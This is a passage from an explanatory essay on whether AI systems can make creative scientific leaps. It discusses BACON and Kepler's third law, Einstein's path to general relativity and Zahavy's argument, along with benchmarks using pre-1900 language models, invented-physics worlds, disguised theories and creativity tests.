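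Chemists went through something similar. Those who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, used it to explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained why metals gain weight when they burn, but it didn't explain the resemblance. If we score each theory by how many important problems it solves, Lavoisier's supporters would count the weight gain and leave out the resemblance, and his opponents might do the reverse, so each side could win by its own count. This seems to be a problem for Yudkowsky, who thinks a change is progress only if some criterion ranks the new state above the old.

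Critics accused Kuhn of making scientific change irrational. In a 1973 lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he answered that scientists keep five values through revolutions. They want theories to be accurate, consistent (with themselves and with other accepted theories), broad in scope, simple, and fruitful (leading to new discoveries).

Kuhn denied that these values provide a rule for choosing between theories, because they are vague and often conflict. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred system. It was simpler in that it did not need an extra circle for each planet to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but calculating a planet's position took just as much work. It also contradicted the physics of the day. Suppose, with invented scores, that Copernicus wins by 3 on simplicity, loses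 by 2 on consistency and ties on everything else. An astronomer who weighs the values equally prefers Copernicus by 1, while one who counts consistency double prefers Ptolemy by 1.

Kuhn thought such disagreement was useful. If all astronomers used the same formula, they would all change theories at the same moment, perhaps before anybody had developed the new theory properly.

Kuhn's list of five values restores a partial criterion. A theory that is better on all five ranks higher however the values are weighted. Newton's astronomy is better than Ptolemy's on all five, and people looking back on a completed revolution can usually call it progress without settling the weights. When astronomers read Copernicus in 1543, neither his theory nor Ptolemy's was better on every value. Kuhn also said that the values are permanent only if we leave them vague, and we can infer little from vague values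 about which theory people will accept or what a scientist should try next.

### Finding Kepler's third law

Johannes Kepler published his third law in 1619. The cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its year, is the same for every planet. Simon's program BACON found the law by combining the two measurements in different ways until one combination stayed constant. It tried the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, and their product if one rose while the other fell.

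The table shows this search on five real planets, with the distance D in multiples of the Earth's and the year P in Earth years:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

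D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

People can do this too. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon describe giving equivalent data to 14 people without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. In *Deriving Kepler's Laws as Kepler Did*, a teacher reports that a class given a simulated solar system and a list of things to try had written all three of Kepler's laws on the board after three and a half hours. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon counts the experiment with Qin as evidence for his view that discovery is ordinary problem solving.

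But Kepler had the necessary data for 17 years before he found the law. He was presumably no slower than the average student, so the students and BACON must have done a smaller part of the work than he did.

### What BACON's programmers supplied

Csikszentmihalyi had already argued this in *Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One* (1988), a reply to Simon. BACON found regularities only with methods its programmers had given it, and only in data they had chosen because they knew the regularities were there. Csikszentmihalyi thought that a reasonably bright school student with the same information would eventually make the same discoveries, and that nobody would call the student creative. Qin and Simon's result, published two years later, therefore fits both views. Csikszentmihalyi wanted a program that could develop its own methods, decide which problems were interesting and refuse to work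 on the others. Deutsch later asked for much the same freedom when he compared an AGI with a chess program.

Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, checks the program against the historical record. The first version of BACON worked on three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and years of 1, 8 and 27, which fit Kepler's law exactly. Heeffer points out that they also fit

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

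and suspects that the programmers chose rules that would find Kepler's law instead. This criticism is weaker than it looks. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can be made to fit almost any three planets, while Kepler's law has one. For a fourth planet at distance 16, the formula gives a year of 69 and Kepler's law gives 64, so a single extra observation would separate them.

Heeffer's history is a stronger objection to BACON as a model of Kepler's discovery. Kepler believed that God had arranged the universe by geometry and musical harmony, so he usually started with a mathematical proportion and then checked whether the planets fitted it. He wrote that the third law came to him on 8 March 1618, but that he rejected it after a faulty calculation and returned to it on 15 May. He did not explain where the idea came from, but nothing else in his book resembles BACON's method of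 working upwards from the numbers.

Old data could also mislead anyone who tried to derive a law from them. Ptolemy's table for light passing from air into water gives angles of refraction of 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees for light arriving at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and each later increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer found that a quadratic formula fits the whole table perfectly, but it is the wrong law. Ptolemy probably adjusted his measurements to fit a pattern that Babylonian astronomers had long used for their tables. BACON found the correct law, which relates the sines of the angles, after its programmers gave it the sines. Kepler worked on the same problem in 1604 by drawing the light rays and guessing which two lengths in the drawing kept a constant ratio. He rejected eleven guesses and never tried the right pair, although both lengths were in his drawing.

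This looks a lot like Popper's conjecture and criticism, and it is also a search. Heeffer accepts that discovery is problem solving and objects only to BACON's version of it.

BACON's programmers also supplied the column of planetary distances, which had taken a scientific revolution to produce. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moved on a small circle whose centre moved round a large one. Astronomers could enlarge both circles together without changing where the planet appeared in the sky, so the observations did not fix how far away it was. Copernicus's system fixed all the distances relative to the Earth's distance from the Sun. When BACON found a law in those distances, it was doing what Kuhn would call normal science.

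Ptolemy's tables implicitly contained the distances. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, dividing the size of the large circle by the size of the small one gives roughly the planet's distance from the Sun. For Mercury and Venus, the small circle has to be divided by the large one. A program that tried every ratio might have found this, but no astronomer had a reason to treat two of the planets differently or to think of the result as a distance. The revolution made the law much easier to find, though a search could already have reached it.

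### Einstein's path to general relativity

Albert Einstein discovered his law of gravity without being given a table of data that already contained it. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses this discovery to argue that language models cannot make this kind of advance. Zahavy, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, takes his account of the steps in Einstein's discovery from the historian of science John Norton.

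In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review of special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory in which nothing travels faster than light. The laws of electricity and magnetism already fitted the theory, and mechanics needed only some changes, but Newton's gravity did not fit. While writing the review, Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity.

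The thought also works in reverse. Imagine a closed lift far out in space, with an engine accelerating it upwards. If a passenger lets go of a lead ball and a wooden one, the floor rises to meet both at the same moment, and to the passenger they seem to fall together, as they would on Earth. In Newton's theory, a falling body on Earth obeys

acceleration = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g

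where gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls the body, inertial mass is its resistance to being accelerated, and g is the strength of gravity. Everything falls alike only if the two masses are always equal. Experimenters had confirmed that they were, to about one part in a billion, but nothing in Newton's theory required it. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside a small closed lift. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

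It follows that gravity bends light. A beam crossing the accelerating lift hits the far wall slightly lower than it started, because the lift moves up in the meantime, and the same must happen in a lift standing on Earth. In a lift three metres wide, the drop is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton, so nobody could have noticed it in a laboratory and worked back to the theory.

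By 1912 Einstein had a theory in which unchanging gravity bends light and slows clocks. He realised he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and learned it with his friend Marcel Grossmann. They found equations very close to the final ones but rejected them, wrongly believing they would not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 they published a clumsier theory instead.

That theory had failed by the summer of 1915. It gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, it could not deal with rotation, and Einstein found a mistake in his argument that no other theory would do. He went back to his earlier idea and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. On 18 November he announced that his equations gave the right orbit for Mercury, and on 25 November he presented their final form:

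Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the matter and energy there, and κ is a constant.

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy sorts reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction derives conclusions from premises. Induction generalises from many cases. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks AI systems have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that neither form of reasoning would have produced the equivalence principle.

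Zahavy argues against induction on the grounds that Einstein had almost no errors to correct. Newton's theory would have been nearly perfect by the standard of a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors. Astronomers knew of one discrepancy, in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a program rewarded for compressing data would also have added a planet, because curved space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

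Zahavy argues that deduction can start only after somebody has supplied the assumptions. He accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that it might even avoid the error that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also grants that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. But he denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He thinks Einstein did this by imagining how it would feel to fall.

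### Conflicts, coincidences and Mercury

Zahavy looks for an error signal in the observations, but a conflict between theories can also provide one. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly. If the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once, although sunlight would keep arriving for another eight minutes. Special relativity forbids any influence from travelling faster than light. Physicists in 1907 therefore had a large error to work on, even though hardly any of it appeared in their measurements.

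Zahavy mentions this conflict and thinks an AI system could find it, much as a program finds a bug in computer code, but he distinguishes finding a bug from fixing it. The history supports this distinction. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had his own theory of gravity, which agreed with special relativity and in which all bodies still fell alike, so a search for consistency alone could have stopped there.

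Mercury's orbit helped to rule out Nordström's theory. The orbit slowly turns, by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. This excess is about one part in 12 million of the angle Mercury travels in a century, so it would barely affect a total of prediction errors, but it was many times larger than the uncertainty in the astronomers' measurements. Attributing the excess to an unseen planet, Vulcan, was also sensible, since astronomers had discovered Neptune in 1846 by explaining an oddity in the orbit of Uranus in the same way.

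The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit did not lead anyone to imagine falling people or curved space, but it was a good test of theories of gravity. Einstein's 1913 theory accounted for only about 18 of the 43 arcseconds, Nordström's predicted that the orbit would turn the wrong way, and Einstein's final theory gave the right figure with no parameters to adjust. Zahavy is probably right that observation did not produce the equivalence principle, but observation helped to select the theory that Einstein built on that principle.

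Another possible objective is unification. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes relativity as progress because it compressed more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure. Zahavy replies that people often see such simplicity only afterwards. Einstein's search went through abandoned equations and a theory that was messier than Newton's.

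Einstein's first step would have earned very little reward for compression in the strict sense. The rule "the two masses are equal" is short and covers every substance, so a program that included the rule had already compressed the data. Explaining the rule would save only the few symbols needed to write it down.

Deutsch's standard fits the case better. In Newton's theory, the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass could differ between lead and wood without affecting the rest of the theory, but in general relativity it can't. A program could count such free choices in a theory and try to reduce them, which would be a fixed objective. But that objective might not have led anyone to general relativity. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years trying and failing to unify gravity with electromagnetism, despite having the same taste in theories and far more experience.

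### Does the jump need a body?

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, such as future versions of Google DeepMind's Genie. A system might then cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. A simulated world is a computer program, so if this worked, it would show that some computations can make Einstein's jump. His argument is therefore about which machines can be creative, and it leaves open whether creativity is a kind of optimisation.

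It is also unclear how much the simulation would contribute. A simulator trained on everyday scenes would show lead and wood falling together in both lifts, but Newton's theory predicts that too. It would be very unlikely to show light bending, because the effect is far too small to have appeared in its training scenes. Someone would still have to guess that the resemblance between gravity and acceleration is exact and extends to all of physics.

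Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that bodily experience may be one route to new hypotheses but denies that every scientific hypothesis needs it. He points to identity abduction, his term for proposing that two things people had studied separately are the same. In his example, an AI model looked at a figure from research on gravitational memory, proposed that the central equations in that research had the same structure as those used to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the match. Farmer says that one such case can refute the claim that machines never do this, but cannot show how often they do. Einstein's proposal that inertial and gravitational mass are the same quantity may also be an identity abduction.

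*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) discusses Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, each equal to the light's frequency times a constant. No physical sensation suggests this, so the example counts against the idea that making such proposals requires a body. But it doesn't show that people make them without data. Balani and Panda think Planck was trying to avoid an older theory's prediction of infinite energy, whereas most historians think he was mainly trying to derive a formula he had just fitted to new measurements.

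Balani and Panda also report Zheng-Xin's reply to Zahavy, which is that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle. This shows that the equivalence principle was not the only route to the equations. But Einstein could not have taken Feynman's route in 1915, because quantum field theory did not exist yet, and other people had to make other jumps before that route was available.

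Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested whether language models can make a small part of the jump, by giving up their usual answer when it breaks a rule. The models had to fill in a missing part of some mathematical tables. Without extra rules, three of the models gave the standard completion in 106 of 108 trials. When rules excluded that completion, they had to invent a more complicated structure, and they succeeded in 159 of 162 trials. However, Csikszentmihalyi's objection to BACON applies here too, because the experimenters supplied the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which rules a theory of gravity should obey.

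### Learning from a few famous cases

Einstein wrote his account of the happiest thought more than ten years after having it, when he already knew where it had led. Notebooks and letters help, but a historian who knows the answer will naturally notice the pages that point towards it.

Hindsight can even change what counts as somebody's discovery. In *Society, Culture, and Person*, Csikszentmihalyi reports the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's argument that Gregor Mendel's pea experiments became a contribution to genetics only in 1900, when William Bateson and others looking for a mechanism of discontinuous inheritance saw what the results implied. If Brannigan is right, Mendel was not aiming for a theory of genes, so it would be a mistake to ask how well he optimised towards one.

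Historians also mostly choose successes. Simon admits that scientists who bungle things or produce little "haven't been much studied". If nine in ten great physicists trusted a strong hunch against the evidence, but so did nine in ten forgotten ones, we would learn nothing about the value of hunches. Kepler is a useful exception, because he recorded his failures. In 1595 he felt he had suddenly understood that the planets' orbits fit around five regular solids nested inside one another. In 1599 he derived the orbits from musical proportions and got Jupiter's distance wrong by about 10%. The same way of thinking probably led him to his third law.

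The methods used to study scientific discovery can correct one another. *What Have Psychologists (And Others) Discovered About the Process of Scientific Discovery?* lists four: history, experiments with non-scientists, observation of working laboratories, and computer models. For Kepler's third law, we have evidence from three of these methods, and it conflicts, because students and a computer program found the law by a method that Kepler seems not to have used. For general relativity, we have only the history of a single discovery. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a kind of rerun for special relativity, in which an AI system would have to discover the theory from only the scientific data available up to 1905.

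## Controlled tests of AI systems

It is hard to test whether an ordinary AI system could rediscover relativity, because its training text describes the theory thousands of times. If the system explains that gravity feels like acceleration inside a closed lift, it may be reasoning or repeating a textbook, and the answer looks the same either way. To separate insight from recall, researchers have kept the answer out of the training text, invented problems with no published answer, or disguised famous cases.

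### The Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving an AI system everything people knew before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery. A committee chooses the discovery and reveals it only after the developers have settled how they will build and train the system, so nobody can tune the system to it. The system trains on data from before the discovery and receives the questions that puzzled scientists then. It can ask for experiments, and a separate team supplies the results of any that were possible at the time. It stops when it has an answer or gives up.

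The questions must not hint at the answer, or even that there is one, and this is hard to avoid. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But relativity predicted that effect, and hardly any physicists were trying to explain it before 1905, so the question reveals part of the answer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test based on general relativity in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, four years before Einstein finished the theory.

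The cut-off year matters a lot. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that the Sun bends starlight, so a system with a 1911 cut-off could read about the step that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. It would still have to find the right mathematics and equations, but Zahavy accepts that a model might manage that. A 1906 cut-off would test whether a system could reach the equivalence principle on its own.

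Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries made by luck or exhaustive search, and want limits on computing time. Someone who thinks creativity is optimisation could accept those limits as a way to measure efficiency. A system that found relativity after checking a trillion theories would have hit a very small target, but inefficiently, as natural selection does. Deutsch would also want to know whether the system could have chosen the problem itself, which a pass would not show because the test supplies the problem.

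### Models that have read only old books

Nobody has run the full test, but several people have trained language models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 on pre-1900 text. It has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. One output suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets. The model did not develop the idea and mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics but did not connect the phenomena.

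The one near miss is weak evidence of insight. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length. A reader who already knows about photons will notice the one answer in many that resembles them. To judge the result, we would need to know how many answers Hla collected and how many other theories of light the model proposed. For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment, and so supplied the step that the model was supposed to find.

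The failures are even harder to interpret, because these models are poor at much easier things. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other models on two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
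|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that on the harder set. The questions are modern, which puts models trained on old texts at some disadvantage, but a model that can't answer them was unlikely to discover relativity. Its failure to do so is therefore almost no evidence about whether a more capable model trained on the same texts would succeed.

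Qwen3-4B beats a model three times its size, so the number of parameters is not the whole problem. TypewriterLM's training text contains about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas modern models train on trillions. Nearly 98% of the text comes from one collection of digitised library books, and papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. The text is also all in English, whereas Einstein and Planck published mostly in German, and the paper from which Einstein and Grossmann learned much of their mathematics was in French.

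People need far less text than this. Someone who read 100 pages a day for 30 years would get through about 440 million words, roughly a hundredth of TypewriterLM's supply. So there may be enough old writing if researchers can find a method that learns as efficiently as a person. Benrimoh and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their test, though they accept that a system could fail on the old data and still make discoveries with today's data.

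The other difficulty is keeping later text out of the training data. A scan of an 1890 book may include a modern introduction or a library's notes, and many scans have the wrong date. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a cleaned version of Hla's model and mentions that the standard one was trained on some text from after 1900. Talkie-1930, which Nick Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, could name the American president of 1936. 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

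Modern knowledge can also enter a model when developers teach it to answer questions, since they usually use examples written by people or other AI systems. Luo and colleagues therefore restricted the answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". A modern AI system wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and people checked the questions for anachronisms. The last stage of Hla's training rewarded the model for discoveries. If these rewards came from a person or system with knowledge of modern physics, they could have nudged the model towards the right answer.

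To check whether later text had leaked into the training data, Luo and colleagues tested models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They measured surprise as −log₂ of the probability a model gave each description, as Yudkowsky does for surprising ideas, and divided it by the description's length. For the old-text models, surprise was higher for events after their cut-offs, while for a modern model it changed little over time. This is good evidence that the cut-offs broadly worked, but it can't rule out a few leaked sentences about curved space, which would be enough to spoil an Einstein test but would hardly affect the average.

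*Chronologic* (2026) shows that Talkie-1930 is still far less capable than a modern model. On questions about what people of a period knew, the instruction-following version of Talkie-1930 scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. But when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, the basic version of Talkie did best of those they compared. Talkie may have learned more than its written answers show, so better training in answering questions could help even without more text.

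Another old-text model, *GPT-1905*, has the same number of parameters as GPT-1900 and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its training data include Planck's early work and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but nothing about relativity, so its cut-off is better for testing whether a model can make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. It presumably shares GPT-1900's other weaknesses.

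### Worlds with different physics

Testing models on invented laws of physics avoids the risk that the answers were in their training data. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three worlds, with five trials per model in each. In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. Another follows Aristotle's physics, which the models' training data almost always presents as mistaken. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a cup and the size of an orbit.

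Without seeing the laws, the models read 10 to 12 plain descriptions of what happens, proposed rules to explain them, restated the rules so that someone else could apply them, and predicted what would happen in new situations. Finally, they reviewed their own work. Each stage took place in a fresh session, and the models could not use words such as "energy" or "inertia". A trial failed if there was a single mistake in the rules, the restatement or any prediction.

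| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These totals understate how well the models did at physics. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. The models passed 9 of 15 trials if only the physics is counted. Claude failed one trial in Aristotle's world because it predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum instead of rejecting the vacuum as impossible. A person might not be able to work out from a dozen everyday observations that a vacuum is impossible. Zhang tested only AI models, so we don't know how people would do.

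In four of its five F = mv trials, Gemini failed because its rules brought back ordinary physics, which the observations contradicted. People solving matchstick equations similarly held on to what they had learned about equations at school.

In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model assumed that some hidden energy was decaying and calculated the measured quantity from that. For example, if a spring's swing starts at 10 cm and shrinks by 1% per second, it should be 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If the energy shrank at that rate instead, the swing would still be about 6 cm, because in ordinary physics energy depends on the square of the swing. A model can therefore state a new rule correctly and still calculate with the old one. GPT-4o had the same problem in Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's design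 tasks.

The models also struggled to see that one rate governed all four kinds of decay, which caused four of their eight failures to find the rules of Decay World. Finding that shared rate is the part of the study closest to a scientific unification. The rest of the study mostly tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar evidence, which is necessary for a scientific revolution but much easier than starting one.

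The models were especially bad at criticising their own work. In trials that contained a mistake, 67% to 83% of their reviews reported no mistake, depending on the world. If Popper and Deutsch are right that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, this is a serious weakness, though another model or an experiment could do the criticising. Newer models may do better on all of this, but Zhang published the prompts and responses, so future models may have been trained on text about these worlds too.

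### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model would progress by itself from predicting where a planet would be, as Kepler could, to explaining why, as Newton could. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in many simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, including in systems it had not seen.

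They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that had already learned something like Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces. This one predicted them badly, and the law that best described its predictions was nonsense. When the researchers repeated this with other samples of solar systems, they got a different nonsensical law each time.

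Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A model that kept track of the board would treat those sequences alike. Instead, the models tended to treat different positions alike if the same next moves were allowed, which was all they needed to track for the task they were trained on.

The same explanation probably applies to the planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict everything in it. Newton also had to explain falling bodies, the Moon and the tides, and a single law covered them all. The transformer had already met its objective almost perfectly, so finding a deeper law would hardly have improved its score. This supports Zahavy's claim that reducing prediction errors need not lead to a new theory. It is much weaker evidence about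 objectives in general, because the researchers rewarded only prediction, and a different objective could also reward using one law for many tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that a transformer did not learn the law of gravity even from a training set of 20 billion tokens. It argues that what a transformer learns about the world depends on its inductive biases, the patterns it tends to prefer when several fit the data. For instance, a model shown only a planet's last few positions could not fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, but it would have enough data to work out the planet's position and speed, which Newton's law uses. However, whoever chose that restriction would supply part of the insight, as BACON's programmers did.

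The orbit model was small and trained only on coordinates, so its failure does not show what a large language model would do with the same data. A large language model could probably write down Newton's law at once, but only because its training data included it.

### Hiding the names

Researchers can also disguise a real discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and asked language models to reconstruct the solutions. An experiment from October 2026 shows why a disguise is useful and how it can fail.

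*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can recognise a reinterpretation, a theory that changes what the observations mean. Before Einstein, Lorentz had explained many of the measurements that Einstein's theory would cover, but his explanation relied on an aether, an undetectable substance that filled space. Einstein's theory kept the successful equations and dropped the aether. Since both theories predicted the same measurements, nobody could choose between them by counting prediction errors.

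The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They gave it pairs of rival theories from three historical cases and two invented ones, and it had to pick the reinterpretation in each pair. They ran each case 12 times with the real names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and the statistics removed. Guessing would be right half the time.

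| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names replaced, the model did no better than chance overall. It still got relativity right every time, apparently because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory even when the variables are renamed. Without relativity, the model's score falls to about 35%. Removing technical terms, as Mishra and colleagues do, may therefore not be enough to disguise a theory whose mathematics is also famous.

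The model could not have remembered the invented cases, yet it scored 83% on them until the names were replaced, so its reliance on names does not prove that it was recalling the history instead of judging the theories. Perhaps the names described what the variables stood for, and the model was reasoning from their meanings. Its 25% on the renamed versions is also lower than guessing would usually give, so something about the renaming may have misled it. With only five cases, the experiment shows that this model depended heavily on names, but leaves it unclear how much of that was memory. A larger model might recognise the structure without the names, or might just be better at working out the original names, so higher scores from newer models will need to be checked on new cases.

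The same paper shows a risk of automating discovery with a fixed test. One way to simplify a complicated system is to find a few quantities that predict their own future. The researchers replaced every state of a system with the number zero. Zero predicts its own future perfectly, so this empty description passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A search for simplicity and self-prediction alone would have ranked it above every real theory. The description failed on every system once the researchers also required it to preserve measurable quantities.

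### Creativity tests for language models

Tests of divergent thinking have their own problem with recall. People have published thousands of unusual uses for a brick, so a model that lists some may have read them. Partly for this reason, researchers also use a test with less to memorise. In *Naming Unrelated Words Predicts Creativity* (2021), Jay Olson and colleagues asked people for ten nouns that were as different from one another as possible. A program takes seven of the words and calculates how far apart their meanings are, judging by how people use them in text:

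score = 100 × average of (1 − similarity), over all 21 pairs

The pair "cat" and "dog" would add little to the average, while "cat" and "parliament" would add much more. People with higher scores tended to do better on other creativity tests.

The word score may not predict how well a model does creative work. It measures how different the words are, not their value, so a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well but could not write a story. In *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored higher when they raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Raising the temperature far enough also makes a story incoherent. The score may work in people because it reflects knowledge and effort that also help with other tasks, but a model can score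 well without having anything that helps with those tasks.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 was better than the average person at naming unrelated words, but it did not beat the more creative people, and humans were still better at creative writing. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were better on average, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs.

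If creativity were just general capability, we would expect these scores to rise as models improve. In *Has the Creativity of Large Language Models Peaked?* (2025), Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta tested 14 models and found no improvement during the previous 18 to 24 months, when models became much better at mathematics and programming. All 14 beat the average person at listing uses for objects, but only 0.28% of their answers were as good as the top 10% of human answers.

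This looks like evidence that creativity and capability can vary separately in machines, as creativity scores and IQ partly do in people. However, developers have trained models much more on problems with checkable answers than on tasks like listing uses for a brick, so the scores may only reflect that difference in training. The tests may also be too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one. These models are now more than a year old, so the plateau may not have lasted.

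Research ideas are a more demanding test, because experts can judge them and then try them. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had specialists in language technology rate ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.64 for novelty, while ideas from other specialists averaged 4.84. The researchers then recruited 43 people to each spend more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's ideas no longer scored higher.

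## Discoveries made by AI systems

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The program had learned from human games before practising against itself, and it estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Shalyt and colleagues cite move 37 as evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit.

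The move fits Yudkowsky's definition of a creative surprise very well. It was good, and its odds of 10,000 to one equal about 13.3 bits, the same as the fire in his engineer's vehicle. But Go has a fixed aim and a clear winner. In 2026 AI systems answered some famous questions in mathematics, where it is harder to tell what the systems contributed and what people had already supplied.

### Points at distance one

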